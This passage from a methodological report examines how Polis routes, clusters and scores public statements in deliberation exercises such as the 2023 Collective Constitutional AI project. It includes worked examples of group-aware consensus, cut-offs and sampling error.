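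Lighter moderation also has a drawback, because it spreads votes across more statements. In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill describe an exercise on AI with over 1,000 Americans that opened with about 150 seed statements. Moderators removed some 300 submissions and kept about 1,000, so they rejected less than a quarter, compared with about three-quarters in 2023. Participants cast an average of 77 votes each, twice as many as in 2023, but the pool was about four times as large. Each statement therefore received about 76 votes on average, compared with 139 in 2023.

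### Routing

Polis shows participants one statement at a time, and they cannot choose the next one. The software picks it at random, but some statements are much more likely to be picked than others. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists the factors that affect a statement's chances: how well it predicts where people stand, how likely it is to foster consensus, how new it is, and how often people pass on it.

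From the source code, Gelauff derived the exact formula. Let A be the number of people who agreed with a statement, P the number who passed and S the total number of votes, including disagreements. The software first calculates adjusted rates of agreement and passing:

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2) and p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

The additions of 1 and 2 give a statement without votes a neutral rate of one half. The weight in the draw is then:

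weight = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

E stands for extremity. Polis places statements on a two-dimensional map according to how people vote on them, and E is a statement's distance from the centre. It tends to be large for statements that divide the opinion groups. The final bracketed term is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

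The table gives the weights for statements at the centre of the map, where E is zero.

| Votes so far | Weight in the draw |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Ten agree | 6.4 |
| Five agree, five disagree | 1.9 |
| Ten disagree | 0.05 |
| Ten pass | 0.0004 |

A statement that ten people have accepted is thus 121 times as likely to come up next as one that ten people have rejected. The adjusted agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11, and the formula squares it. With 30 votes each, the accepted statement is 961 times as likely to come up. Extremity can offset this, but after ten votes the rejected statement's E + 1 would have to be 11 times as large as the accepted statement's to make them equally likely. An evenly split statement needs much less extremity. Raising its extremity from 0 to 1 increases its weight from 1.9 to 7.6, which is more than the weight of a unanimously accepted statement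 with an extremity of 0. This is why The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* can describe divisive statements as more likely to appear, although the formula also rewards agreement.

The wording of a statement can therefore affect how many people see it. Suppose ten voters all oppose medical advice from chatbots. If the statement reads "The AI should give medical advice", all ten disagree and it is rarely shown again. If it reads "The AI should not give medical advice", all ten agree and it continues to be shown. A statement can also become less likely to be shown if the first few people to see it pass. Passing may mean that the statement is unclear, but The Computational Democracy Project notes a debate over whether people also pass on expert contributions because of their technical language. In an exercise about AI, that could keep voters from seeing some of the best-informed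 proposals.

Standard Polis has not always used this formula. It gave every statement the same weight until January 2018, and Gelauff found that a software bug restored equal weights from March 2025 to July 2026. Conveners who used Polis in those 16 months and relied on its documentation would have described their procedure incorrectly.

Standard Polis used the weighted draw at the time of the 2023 exercise, but the team ran a modified version, and it is unknown whether this kept the same routing. The released vote counts make an even draw very unlikely. The seed favouring the common good over individual rights received 953 votes, while the opposing seed, which favoured individual liberty over collective welfare, received 131. Both were available from the start, and their overall agreement rates were similar, at 59 and 57 per cent. Sampling noise is about 3 points either way for the first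 and about 8 for the second, so the exercise measured opinion on one side of this dispute much more precisely than on the other.

### Small and large pools

Routing matters less when people can finish the whole pool, because the software then affects only the order of the statements. Gelauff compared conversations in which participants tended to vote on most of the statements with open-ended ones that had more statements than people could finish. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in the first kind and 15 per cent in the second, which is close to the 14 per cent in the 2023 exercise. In a first session, people also cast slightly more votes in the smaller pools (33 against 27) in the same amount of time. The prospect of finishing may have encouraged them, but the conversations also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

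Small pools leave less room for the public's own proposals, and a convener can calculate the trade-off in advance. If a thousand people cast 38 votes each and the software distributes those votes evenly, about 127 statements can receive 300 votes each. That is less than half the size of the 2023 pool.

People who vote early usually don't return to vote on statements proposed later. In Gelauff's data, only about 8.5 per cent of participants came back for a second session. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests ending submissions before voting ends, for instance after the first week of a two-week conversation, so that the last statements have time to collect votes.

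### How much agreement is normal on Polis

Most statements in Polis conversations draw more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff found this pattern in 81.7 per cent of 21,432 statements that had at least ten votes from people other than their author. Participants' statements won majority support more often than the opening seeds did (84.2 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent) and drew a smaller share of disagree votes (17 per cent compared with 29.4 per cent).

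Several parts of the procedure make agreement more common. People mostly propose statements they believe in, and they may phrase them so that others can agree. Moderators remove much of the abusive and confusing material. The routing formula then shows popular statements far more often than unpopular ones, which raises the share of "agree" among all votes cast.

Routing probably does not explain most of the pattern, though. If disliked statements dropped out before they had many votes, the share of statements with net agreement should be much higher among those with more votes. It rises only from 80.2 per cent among statements with at least one vote to 83.6 per cent among those with at least fifty. Gelauff proposes a better test, comparing conversations from the months of the bug with those from other years, but has not carried it out.

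People who vote on short statements about other subjects usually agree too, so high agreement in an exercise about AI is not in itself a finding about AI. Huang and colleagues took the low polarisation in their data as a sign that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". To attribute the agreement to the topic, a convener would have to show that it exceeds the normal level for comparable statements.

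All 21 seeds in the 2023 data won majority support, whereas about 30 per cent of seeds normally fail to. Americans may agree more about chatbots than other publics do about other subjects. The team may also have written seeds that were unusually easy to agree with, since few people would vote in favour of torture or threats. Comparing the statements that participants wrote would be more informative, but the analyst should then exclude the "agree" vote that Polis automatically records for each statement's author, as Gelauff did.

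### What to fix in advance and what to log

Before recruiting anyone, a convener should write down the screening questions and the rules for admitting statements, with examples of borderline cases. Two moderators can then independently classify the same sample of submissions, and how often they disagree shows how much the outcome depends on who moderates. The convener should also decide whether seeds may enter the constitution or serve only as examples. If seeds may enter, the convener should mark them in the published list and state where they came from.

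The convener should record the routing formula and software version, and set a minimum number of votes a statement needs before anyone scores it. The convener should also reserve part of each person's session, perhaps ten statements, for a random draw in which every statement in the pool has an equal chance of selection. Earlier participants' opinions don't affect this draw, so the resulting votes can be used to check the weighted draw.

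Standard exports from Polis are not enough to reconstruct all this later. They record what happened but rarely when, as Gelauff found when trying to infer moderators' decisions from the times of votes. Nor can a convener edit a statement on Polis. Correcting one means rejecting the original and submitting a new version, and the export does not link the two. A convener therefore needs a separate log that contains:

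- the number of people whom each screening question excluded;
- every submission in its original wording, with any rewritten version linked to it;
- each moderation decision, with its time, its reason and the person who made it;
- every statement shown to each participant, including those that drew no response, with the time and its weight in the draw;
- any change to the software or its settings while voting was open.

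Outsiders can use much of this information if organisers publish it in a table. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* shows the statements from a deliberation on how AI represents religious and cultural traditions, marks the seed statements, and gives the total votes and each group's agreement rate. It greys out any rate based on fewer than five votes in a group and lists the three entries that the organisers excluded, one of which was a test message.

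## Sorting participants into opinion groups

A rule that rewards agreement across groups can only be applied once participants have been sorted into groups. The convener can define the groups beforehand, for instance by age or party, or have an algorithm group people who voted alike. Polis uses an algorithm, and the groups it forms affect whose objections count most under group-aware consensus. Thirty people who reject a statement lower its score far more if they make up most of a small group than if they belong to a large one.

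### The table of votes

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the platform's developers, describes a calculation that starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty; in the 2023 exercise, about six in seven were.

The software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call the number seven "somewhat arbitrary", and The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and says the threshold is sometimes stricter. In a Polis conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan, moderation and this threshold together left 1,238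 of the nearly 2,000 participants.

In an invented example of the calculation, six people vote on four statements. The statements are that an AI should give medical advice, suggest diagnoses, tell jokes and be honest. The example ignores the seven-vote minimum.

| Person | Medical advice | Diagnoses | Jokes | Honesty | Final position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | (1.41, 1) |
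| 2 | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree | (1.41, −1) |
| 3 | Agree | Agree | No vote | Agree | (1.63, 0) |
| 4 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree | (−1.41, 1) |
| 5 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | (−1.41, −1) |
| 6 | Disagree | Disagree | No vote | No vote | (−2, 0) |

Two people agreed with the statement on jokes and two disagreed, so persons 3 and 6 receive the average, 0. Everyone who voted on the honesty statement agreed, so person 6 receives +1. If person 6 had seen that statement and passed, the value would have been 0. Passing on a popular statement therefore places someone further from the majority than not voting at all.

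### From many statements to two dimensions

Each statement is a dimension along which participants can differ, and 275 dimensions are too many to draw on a map. Polis uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce them to two. The first is the direction along which participants differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference.

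The method first subtracts each column's average. In the example, this turns every value for honesty into zero, so a statement everyone agrees with has no effect on the map. Each person votes the same way on both medical statements, so the method combines those statements into the first direction. Person 1's position on it is (1 + 1)/√2, or 1.41. The second direction is the vote on jokes. The two directions together preserve all the differences between the six people, with 75 per cent of the variation on the first and 25 per cent on the second.

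Maps of real conversations lose much more of the variation. In the Uber conversation, the first direction captured 22 per cent and the second 6.2 per cent, so the groups reflected only about 28 per cent of the differences in the table. Much of the rest may have been quirks of individual votes, but it could also have included a serious disagreement on a subject that few statements covered.

People who vote on few statements end up near the centre of the map, because their missing votes are filled in with averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's position by √(C/V), where C is the number of statements and V is the number that the person voted on. Person 3 has voted on three of four statements, so the factor is 1.15 and the first coordinate grows from 1.41 to 1.63. Person 6 has voted on two, so the factor is 1.41 and the coordinate goes from −1.41 to −2, which makes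 the person with the fewest votes the most extreme.

This happened because person 6 saw only the two most divisive statements. The correction assumes that people's first votes are representative of how they would vote on the rest, but Polis's routing tends to show divisive statements early. Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing violates the assumption and describe their treatment of missing data as "somewhat ad hoc". They also report a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as ones the participant had voted on. If the bug was still present in 2023, when moderators removed about 850 statements, it would have cut the average participant's factor from 2.7 to close to 1. People with fewer votes would then have stayed nearer the centre, where a small change in position can move someone into another group.

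### From the map to groups

Polis divides the people on the map into k groups using k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between people and their group's centre.

Suppose k is 2 and the centres start at persons 1 and 4. Persons 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre, and persons 5 and 6 to the second. The centres move to (1.49, 0) and (−1.61, 0), nobody switches, and the algorithm stops. One group accepts medical advice from an AI and the other rejects it. In a large conversation, the software first makes 100 small clusters and then groups those, mainly to reduce the data it has to send when new votes arrive.

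The software repeats this for two, three, four and five groups and compares the results using the silhouette coefficient. For each person, *a* is the average distance to others in the same group and *b* is the average distance to members of the nearest other group. The person's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so it approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. In the example, the average score is 0.58 for two groups and 0.35 for the best division into three, so Polis would report two. To keep the display steady, Polis changes the number of groups only after the same new number has scored highest four times in a row.

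The coefficient needs a second group for comparison, so it can never select a single group. If opinions vary continuously, with no gaps between clusters, k-means still divides the participants, and people on either side of a boundary may agree on almost everything. A convener who wants to describe the groups as distinct should therefore publish the coefficient for each number of groups, because low values for all of them suggest that opinions vary continuously.

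The number of statements on each subject also affects which disagreement defines the groups. In the example, the two groups differ over medicine, while members of each group disagree among themselves about jokes. If the pool instead contained one statement about medicine and three about jokes, and persons 3 and 6 took opposite sides on jokes, the two groups would differ over jokes. The convener can cause this change unintentionally by writing more seed statements on one subject or deleting fewer of its near-duplicates.

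### Objections to the method

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) criticizes each step. Filling empty cells attributes views to people who never expressed them, which Grossi considers questionable in a democratic process. However, Polis uses the filled values only to place people on the map. It calculates a group's agreement rate from the votes members cast, so the harm is limited to putting some people in the wrong group. Remesh, by contrast, uses predicted votes in its agreement rates.

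Grossi also points out that principal components analysis was not designed for votes with only two values, and that k-means can leave some people far from their group's centre. A low total distance does not guarantee that every sizeable set of people has a centre that represents them. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) proposes a stricter standard, under which any set containing at least 1/k of the participants is entitled to one of the k centres. A division fails this standard if such a set could choose a new centre that is closer to every member than their current one.

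Consider 100 people on a line, with 50 at position 0, 48 at position 1 and two at position 20. When set to form two groups, k-means puts the two distant people in one group and the other 98 in the second, with a centre at 0.49. The 50 people at 0 are half the total and would all be closer to a centre at 0, so the division fails the fairness standard. A consensus rule would then give the two distant people a near-veto, while the 50 people at 0 would share a group with the 48 who disagree with them. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* gives cases in which every fair division is arbitrarily worse than the best one by the k-means measure.

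The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges on its page *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find groups and that k-means, an old and simple technique, can detect only a limited range of patterns. The project keeps it because the results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. These are advantages in a public exercise, where participants should be able to understand why the software put them in a group.

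### The two groups in Collective Constitutional AI

The 2023 team used this standard method, and Huang and colleagues show groups of 708 and 386 people. These add up to 1,094, or 92 more than the 1,002 participants in the same paper. The groups probably include participants whom the team later removed as invalid. In the team's announcement, Huang and colleagues note that their figure of the groups shows the raw data, before they removed invalid participants and statements, and that the final numbers differ slightly. The similar figure in the paper has no such note.

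If the team removed 92 people and everyone else stayed in the same group, the smaller group had between 294 and 386 members, or 29 to 39 per cent of the final sample. Since participants voted on one statement in seven on average, that group would have cast only about 40 to 55 votes on an average statement. When a group is evenly divided, the margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 percentage points either way.

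The announcement reports that Polis identified two groups despite a high degree of consensus. Two is the smallest number the software can select, so the count alone is not evidence that Americans fall into two camps over AI. The groups' disagreement over the common good and individual liberty is better evidence, because it concerns the content of their views.

### How much the groups depend on the software

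Polis updates its groups as votes arrive. Each update starts from the previous one's map, group centres and number of groups, which saves computing time. As a result, two conversations with identical final votes can end with different groups if the votes came in a different order.

Gelauff measured the effect by calculating the groups from scratch using the final votes in 112 conversations, with the other settings unchanged. The new number of groups matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in nine.

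| Number of groups | Reported by Polis, in 114 conversations | Recomputed from final votes, in 112 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The rule that a new number of groups must come out best four times in a row may explain some of the increases, because a conversation can end before the software adopts the new number. The comparison also covers only the number of groups. Two calculations can both produce two groups but divide the participants differently, so the groups themselves may have matched in fewer than 70 conversations.

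Gelauff also tried and failed to recover the reported groups from the exported data. The exports preserve the final state of the calculation but not the earlier states that led to it, and the code contained several bugs. So even an outsider with every vote from a conversation may be unable to confirm who was in which group.

The groups depend little on the random starting point of Polis's first calculation. When Gelauff tried six different starting points across 180 conversations, the groupings were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases. Polis may also have reported the right number of groups in the other 42 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better, and deciding which number suits a conversation would take a closer study of what its participants disagreed about.

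A convener can keep the order of votes from affecting the groups by cleaning the data after voting closes and calculating the groups once, from the final table. Red Dwarf, an open-source version of the Polis calculations maintained by Polis Community, lets the analyst set the lowest and highest number of groups to consider. The convener should consider the sample size when choosing those limits, and choose them before seeing which statements would benefit. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis reported five groups among 104 online voters. The groups averaged 21 people. Even if everyone in a group of that size votes on a statement, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way when the group is evenly divided.

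### Groups fixed in advance

Groups based on party, age or religion do not change with the order of votes or the number of statements on a subject. Results for these groups are also easy to understand. When Konya and colleagues report support of at least 70 to 75 per cent across splits by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, a reader knows which people the figures describe. "At least 70 per cent in Group B" would mean little without an account of Group B's opinions.

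Such groups protect people whom a society has reasons to treat as a group, even when they vote differently from one another on most statements. An algorithm can easily overlook these people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants are disabled, that they are spread evenly across two opinion groups, and that they all reject a statement everyone else accepts. Each group's agreement rate is then 95 per cent, so the statement looks like common ground. If disabled participants are counted as a separate category, their agreement rate is zero. The algorithm would separate them only if they voted differently from other people on many statements.

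Opinion groups can protect minorities that no one thought to ask about, such as people of all ages and parties who strongly oppose restrictions on chatbots. They can also reveal divisions within a familiar category. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) applied a different clustering method to the votes of members of the US Congress on 16 issues. It found three large groups, of 145, 125 and 83 members, and two smaller ones, of 36 and 28, rather than two parties. A rule that compares only Democrats with Republicans would average over the disagreements within each party.

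Clusters can also show more disagreement than party labels do. *Do two parties represent the US?* (2017) found that two clusters in US opinion surveys had average positions further apart than those of the two parties, and concluded that clusters further apart represent public opinion better. The wider gap is partly a product of the method, because clustering is designed to find groups that differ, whereas members of the same party may disagree on many of the survey's issues. For a convener, though, it means that a statement supported by both opinion groups has usually overcome more disagreement than one supported by both parties, at least on the issues that separate the clusters.

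An algorithm can group participants using only their votes, provided that they cast enough of them on overlapping sets of statements, whereas predefined groups require personal information, which some participants may not want to give. Huang and colleagues chose not to use demographic details in their analysis, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Their paper therefore does not show whether the smaller opinion group was older, poorer or otherwise demographically different from the larger one.

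A representative sample also includes too few people from small categories. A community that makes up 2 per cent of the public would have about 20 members among 1,002 participants. At the 2023 rate of voting, only about three of them would have voted on an average statement. To protect such a community with a predefined group, a convener would have to recruit extra members or ask all the members to vote on the same short list of statements.

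A convener who has both votes and personal information can calculate agreement rates for opinion groups and demographic groups. If a statement has high agreement in every opinion group but low agreement among religious participants, for example, the convener can ask those participants what they object to before deciding whether to include it in the constitution.

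## Scoring agreement and setting the cut-off

Once participants are in groups, the convener turns each statement's votes into a single score and sets the minimum score for entering the constitution. In 2023 the score was group-aware consensus, and the cut-off fell at about 0.723. Many statements scored close to the cut-off, so a couple of votes could decide whether one of them became a principle.

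### Three scores

Let p stand for the share of a group's votes on a statement that are "agree", and let k be the number of groups. Three common scores are:

- overall agreement: all "agree" votes divided by all votes on the statement, whichever group they come from;
- group-aware consensus: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, the groups' agreement rates multiplied together;
- the minimum rule: the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ.

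Of the three scores, overall agreement is the most like an ordinary election. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that selecting statements by their "agree" votes is the same task as electing a committee by approval voting, where people approve as many candidates as they like and those with the most approvals win. Voters in an election see every candidate, but participants in the Taiwanese Uber conversation voted on an average of 10.57 out of 197 statements. A plain count of approvals would mostly favor the statements that more people saw. For example, the 2023 seed on the common good collected about 560 approvals, four times as many as the average statement would have had if everyone who voted on it had agreed. All three scores therefore use shares of the votes cast.

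The scores can disagree even with only two groups. This example uses the groups of 708 and 386 people from the 2023 exercise and assumes that everyone votes on two invented statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 708 | Agree, group of 386 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 75% | 0.905 | 0.743 | 0.75 |
| Y | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.85 |

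X ranks first on overall agreement and group-aware consensus, while Y ranks first under the minimum rule. Group-aware consensus ranks X higher even though X has less support in the smaller group, and even though Small and colleagues present the measure as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. This happens because the measure multiplies the groups' agreement rates. Going from Y to X multiplies the larger group's rate by 1.16 and divides the smaller group's by only 1.13, so the score rises. Near-unanimity in one group can therefore make up for doubts in another. The minimum rule prevents this, and X would still score 0.75 under it even if the whole larger group agreed.

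This compensation is limited because a product of shares is never larger than its smallest factor. With a cut-off of 0.723, every statement that qualified in 2023 needed at least 72.3 per cent agreement in both groups. In their announcement, Huang and colleagues describe keeping the statements that passed "a threshold of consensus within both groups", which sounds like a separate test for each group. But a statement with 84 per cent agreement in each group scores 0.706 and fails, while X passes with only 75 per cent in the smaller group, which could not happen if each group had to meet the same threshold.

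### Which statements the choice of score affects

Many statements get the same result under any of the three scores. If the two groups of 2023 voted in proportion to their sizes, a statement needs about 82 per cent overall agreement to reach 0.723 when all the dissenters belong to the larger group, and about 90 per cent when they all belong to the smaller one. Statements above 90 per cent therefore always qualify and those below 82 per cent never do. Between those figures, the result depends on how the dissenters are divided between the groups.

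The seeds on the common good and on individual liberty lie far below this range. Huang and colleagues cite them as examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups, but a head count would have excluded them too. Half of all statements scored at least 0.70, which means that each statement in that half had about 70 per cent agreement or more in both groups. The two seeds had 59 and 57 per cent overall. Fewer than half of the statements qualified, so neither seed would have made a list of that length under any of the three scores.

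Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared overall approval and the minimum rule using Americans' answers on Remesh to six questions about protests. They grouped the participants by political leaning and had each method select a small number of answers. On the two most divisive questions, selecting the answers with the most approvals left about as many people without an answer they approved of as random selection did, or more. The most popular answers tended to be similar, so the same people approved of several of them. The minimum rule consistently left out fewer people.

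On the other four questions, even five answers drawn at random left out less than 5 per cent of participants. The 2023 exercise was probably more like these four, since agreement was high and the list was long. If so, the choice of score would have affected which borderline statements entered the constitution more than whether people found anything in it they supported.

### Pass votes

In Polis's formula, Small and colleagues divide a group's "agree" votes by all its votes on the statement, including passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

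A convener could instead leave passes out and divide only by agreements plus disagreements. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 of 100 people agree with a statement, five disagree and 35 pass. With passes included, the agreement rate is 60 per cent and the product is 0.36. Without them, the rate is 92 per cent and the product is 0.85. Leaving out passes therefore moves the statement from far below the 2023 cut-off to well above it on the same votes.

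Passes are common enough to affect a statement's score. Gelauff found that the median participant passed on 9.5 per cent of statements in a first session, and that one participant in ten passed on at least 47 per cent. If 9.5 per cent of each of two groups pass on a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores only 0.82.

How to treat passes depends on what a pass means and what the convener wants to establish. The button in the 2023 exercise read "Pass / Unsure", so it covered people who were undecided, did not understand the statement or did not care. A convener who wants to say that participants positively support each principle should count passes against a statement. A convener who only wants to avoid principles that people object to could leave passes out, but should then require a minimum total of agree and disagree votes. Otherwise, a statement that nearly everyone passed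 on could qualify with only a few agree votes.

### Smoothing small counts

If only three members of a group vote on a statement and all agree, its raw agreement rate is 100 per cent, but three votes are weak evidence of how the rest of the group would vote. Polis therefore smooths each group's rate by adding 1 to the "agree" votes and 2 to the total, as it does in the routing formula. Three agreements out of three become 4/5, or 0.80, while 300 out of 300 become 0.997. Huang and colleagues took their score from Small and colleagues, so they presumably smoothed their counts as well.

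Smoothing pulls every rate towards 50 per cent. Most statements on Polis have much more support than that, so smoothing usually lowers their scores, especially when they have few votes. A statement with exactly 85 per cent agreement in both groups has an unsmoothed score of 0.7225. If its votes are divided in proportion to the groups' sizes, its smoothed score is 0.704 with 139 votes (the average), 0.713 with 272 (the number the median seed received) and 0.720 with 953. A popular statement therefore scores slightly higher when more people vote on it, even if the level of agreement stays the same. The median seed's advantage of 0.009 over an equally popular statement with an average number of votes is small, but it is more than a third of the distance between the median score and the cut-off.

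A convener can reduce this effect by pulling each rate towards the pool's average agreement rate instead of 50 per cent, or by collecting about the same number of votes on each statement.

The "agree" vote that Polis records automatically for each author also affects agreement rates based on few votes. If seven of ten other voters in a group agree, the author's vote raises the raw rate from 70 to 73 per cent. That vote may not reflect the author's opinion. Gelauff used authors' votes on similar statements to predict their views of their own. This was possible for 6,980 statements, and Gelauff predicted disagreement for 18.5 per cent of them. Some of those predictions are surely wrong, but removing the automatic votes before scoring has no drawback.

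### What happens when the number of groups changes

Each additional group adds another factor below 1 to the product, so the same level of support produces a lower score.

| Number of groups | Score with 85% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Reusing the cut-off of 0.723 in a conversation with five groups would require near-unanimity. Smoothing makes the requirement even stricter. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, a statement received about 80 votes. If everyone agrees with such a statement and the votes divide evenly among the groups, its smoothed score is 0.95 with two groups of 40 and 0.75 with five groups of 16.

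Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) describes a conversation in Oxford in which 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements and fell into three opinion groups. Each group cast about nine votes per statement, so even a statement with unanimous agreement would score around 0.75. The most popular statement, that people should always be able to reach a real person in government services, had 97 per cent agreement and no disagreement, but would have been borderline by the 2023 standard.

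Taking the kth root of the product, where k is the number of groups, gives the geometric mean of the groups' agreement rates. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in every group then scores 0.85 however many groups there are. The root does not change the ranking within a single exercise, so it makes no difference to a convener who takes the top 50 statements. It does matter to a convener who uses a fixed cut-off score, compares two exercises, or wants to see what would happen with a different number of groups. The root removes only the direct effect of the number of groups, so scores still depend on who belongs to which group and on smoothing.

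The minimum rule, by contrast, tends to understate support when there are many groups, because the lowest of several noisy rates is likely to be low partly by chance. If true agreement is 85 per cent in every group and 139 votes are split evenly among the groups, the lowest observed rate will average about 83 per cent with two groups and 77 per cent with five. Before smoothing, the product does not have this bias if errors in different groups are independent, because errors in both directions then cancel out on average.

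### How the cut-off came to be 0.723

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at the agreement score where the public list had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's constitution, which had 95. That score happened to be 0.723.

The team matched the lists in length for two reasons. It wanted to compare a model trained on each, and a difference in length could have confused the comparison. It also worried that training might fail, because it planned to use Anthropic's existing algorithms unchanged and did not know how they would handle a much longer or more repetitive constitution. These are good reasons in a research experiment, but they have no connection with how much agreement a principle should have. A later convener who adopts 0.723 as a standard of consensus is using a threshold chosen to match the length of a list that Anthropic's staff had written earlier.

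The reported scores are easier to interpret as agreement rates, so the last column gives the rate that would produce each score if both groups had the same rate.

| Statistic for the 275 statements | Group-aware consensus | Equivalent agreement in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.04 | 20% |
| Mean | 0.64 | 80% |
| Median | 0.70 | 84% |
| Cut-off | 0.723 | 85% |
| Highest | 0.96 | 98% |

The mean is lower than the median because a minority of unpopular statements pulls it down. "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister" were among those left off the list for low overall agreement, and both fell well below the cut-off. The cut-off also separated statements with about 85 per cent support from others with about 84 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish consensus from controversy.

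Huang and colleagues mention another option besides picking a different threshold or counting principles instead of ideas, which is to keep every statement and use the scores as weights. Training would then draw popular principles more often, and a statement scoring 0.722 would have almost the same influence as one scoring 0.724, instead of none. But unpopular statements would gain influence too. Since the scores average 0.64 and range up to 0.96, the less popular half of the pool would receive between 25 and 45 per cent of all draws. The model would also train on statements favouring the common good and statements favouring individual liberty, with no rule for choosing between them. A convener could limit these effects by raising the scores to a high power before using them as weights, or by combining the weights with a low cut-off.

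Conveners who do want a cut-off can fix either the length of the list or the level of agreement, but not both. With a fixed length, a divided public could end up with principles that many people reject, while a public that agrees on nearly everything will have popular statements left out. With a fixed level, nobody knows in advance how long the constitution will be. *Chain of Alignment* fixed the level, using two thresholds. These were also somewhat arbitrary, but a reader can at least understand what they guarantee. Combining a fixed level with a maximum length would keep out principles that many people reject and stop the constitution from becoming too long.

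### Sampling error at the cut-off

An average of 139 votes per statement is too few to distinguish 84 from 85 per cent support. If the groups voted in proportion to their sizes, about 90 of those votes came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. Suppose that true agreement is 85 per cent in both, which puts a statement right at the cut-off. The standard error, a measure of the typical size of chance errors, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p based on n votes:

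- larger group: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90) = 0.038
- smaller group: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) = 0.051

The standard error of the product combines the two, after multiplying each by the other group's agreement rate:

√((0.85 × 0.038)² + (0.85 × 0.051)²) = 0.054

This is more than twice the gap of 0.023 between the median score and the cut-off. A statement whose true score is 0.70 would reach the cut-off by chance about one time in three, and one whose true score is 0.75 would miss it about three times in ten. If two people in the smaller group had switched from "disagree" to "agree" on a typical statement with the median score, its score would have risen by about 0.034, enough for the statement to enter the constitution.

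The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The statement has an average number of votes. Leaving out the seeds, the average is about 119, which raises the standard error to 0.058. For a seed with 272 votes it is 0.039.
- The people who voted on a statement are a random sample of their group. Weighted routing could break this assumption, and the resulting error could be larger or smaller.
- The groups are fixed and everyone is in the right one. In reality, another set of votes could also have produced other groups.
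- The aim is to estimate the opinion of the wider public. If the aim is only to know how the 1,002 participants would have voted on everything, the standard error falls slightly, to 0.050, because about one in seven of them did vote on each statement.
- The rates are unsmoothed.

Even if all 1,002 participants had voted on all 275 statements, the standard error for the wider public would still have been about 0.02. An exercise of this size cannot reliably rank the statements in the middle of such a pool, whichever score it uses.

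After the main vote, a convener could accept the clear winners, drop the clear losers and put perhaps 60 borderline statements to a second sample. If a thousand people cast 38 votes each, every borderline statement would get about 630 new votes, and the standard error from those votes alone would be about 0.025. The second vote would also correct a bias in the first. Statements that narrowly qualify are disproportionately those that chance favored, so their first scores tend to overstate their support.

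### Recounting the votes

An analyst could use the published votes from 2023 to count how many statements would enter or leave the list under a different score or cut-off. The analyst could not get this count from the standard error above, because the count depends on how many statements lie close to the cut-off.

To do a recount, an analyst needs the number of agreements, disagreements and passes for each statement in each group. According to The Computational Democracy Project, a standard Polis export contains the text of every statement with its total agreements and disagreements, and a complete vote history with an identifier for each voter. The totals are enough to calculate overall agreement when passes are left out. For the other two scores, the analyst has to combine the individual votes with a record of each voter's group.

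Gelauff describes two sources of error in working with Polis data. Polis's database stores "agree" as −1 and "disagree" as +1, while the export reverses the signs, so an analyst who confuses the two will rank the statements in reverse order. Exports also retain votes on statements that moderators later rejected. Gelauff's collection contained 180,944 such votes, and anyone who recalculates scores has to remove them.

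To compare the three scores fairly, the analyst should choose cut-offs that give lists of the same length. A cut-off of 0.723 under the minimum rule would admit a statement with 75 per cent agreement in both groups, although the product of those rates is 0.56. The longer list would reflect the looser standard as well as the different score. If both groups agree at the same rate, a product of 0.723 corresponds to a minimum of 0.85.

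### The polarisation index

Besides scoring statements for selection, Huang and colleagues measured how divided the participants were. The formula for their polarisation index, which had a median of 0.25, is:

1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts.

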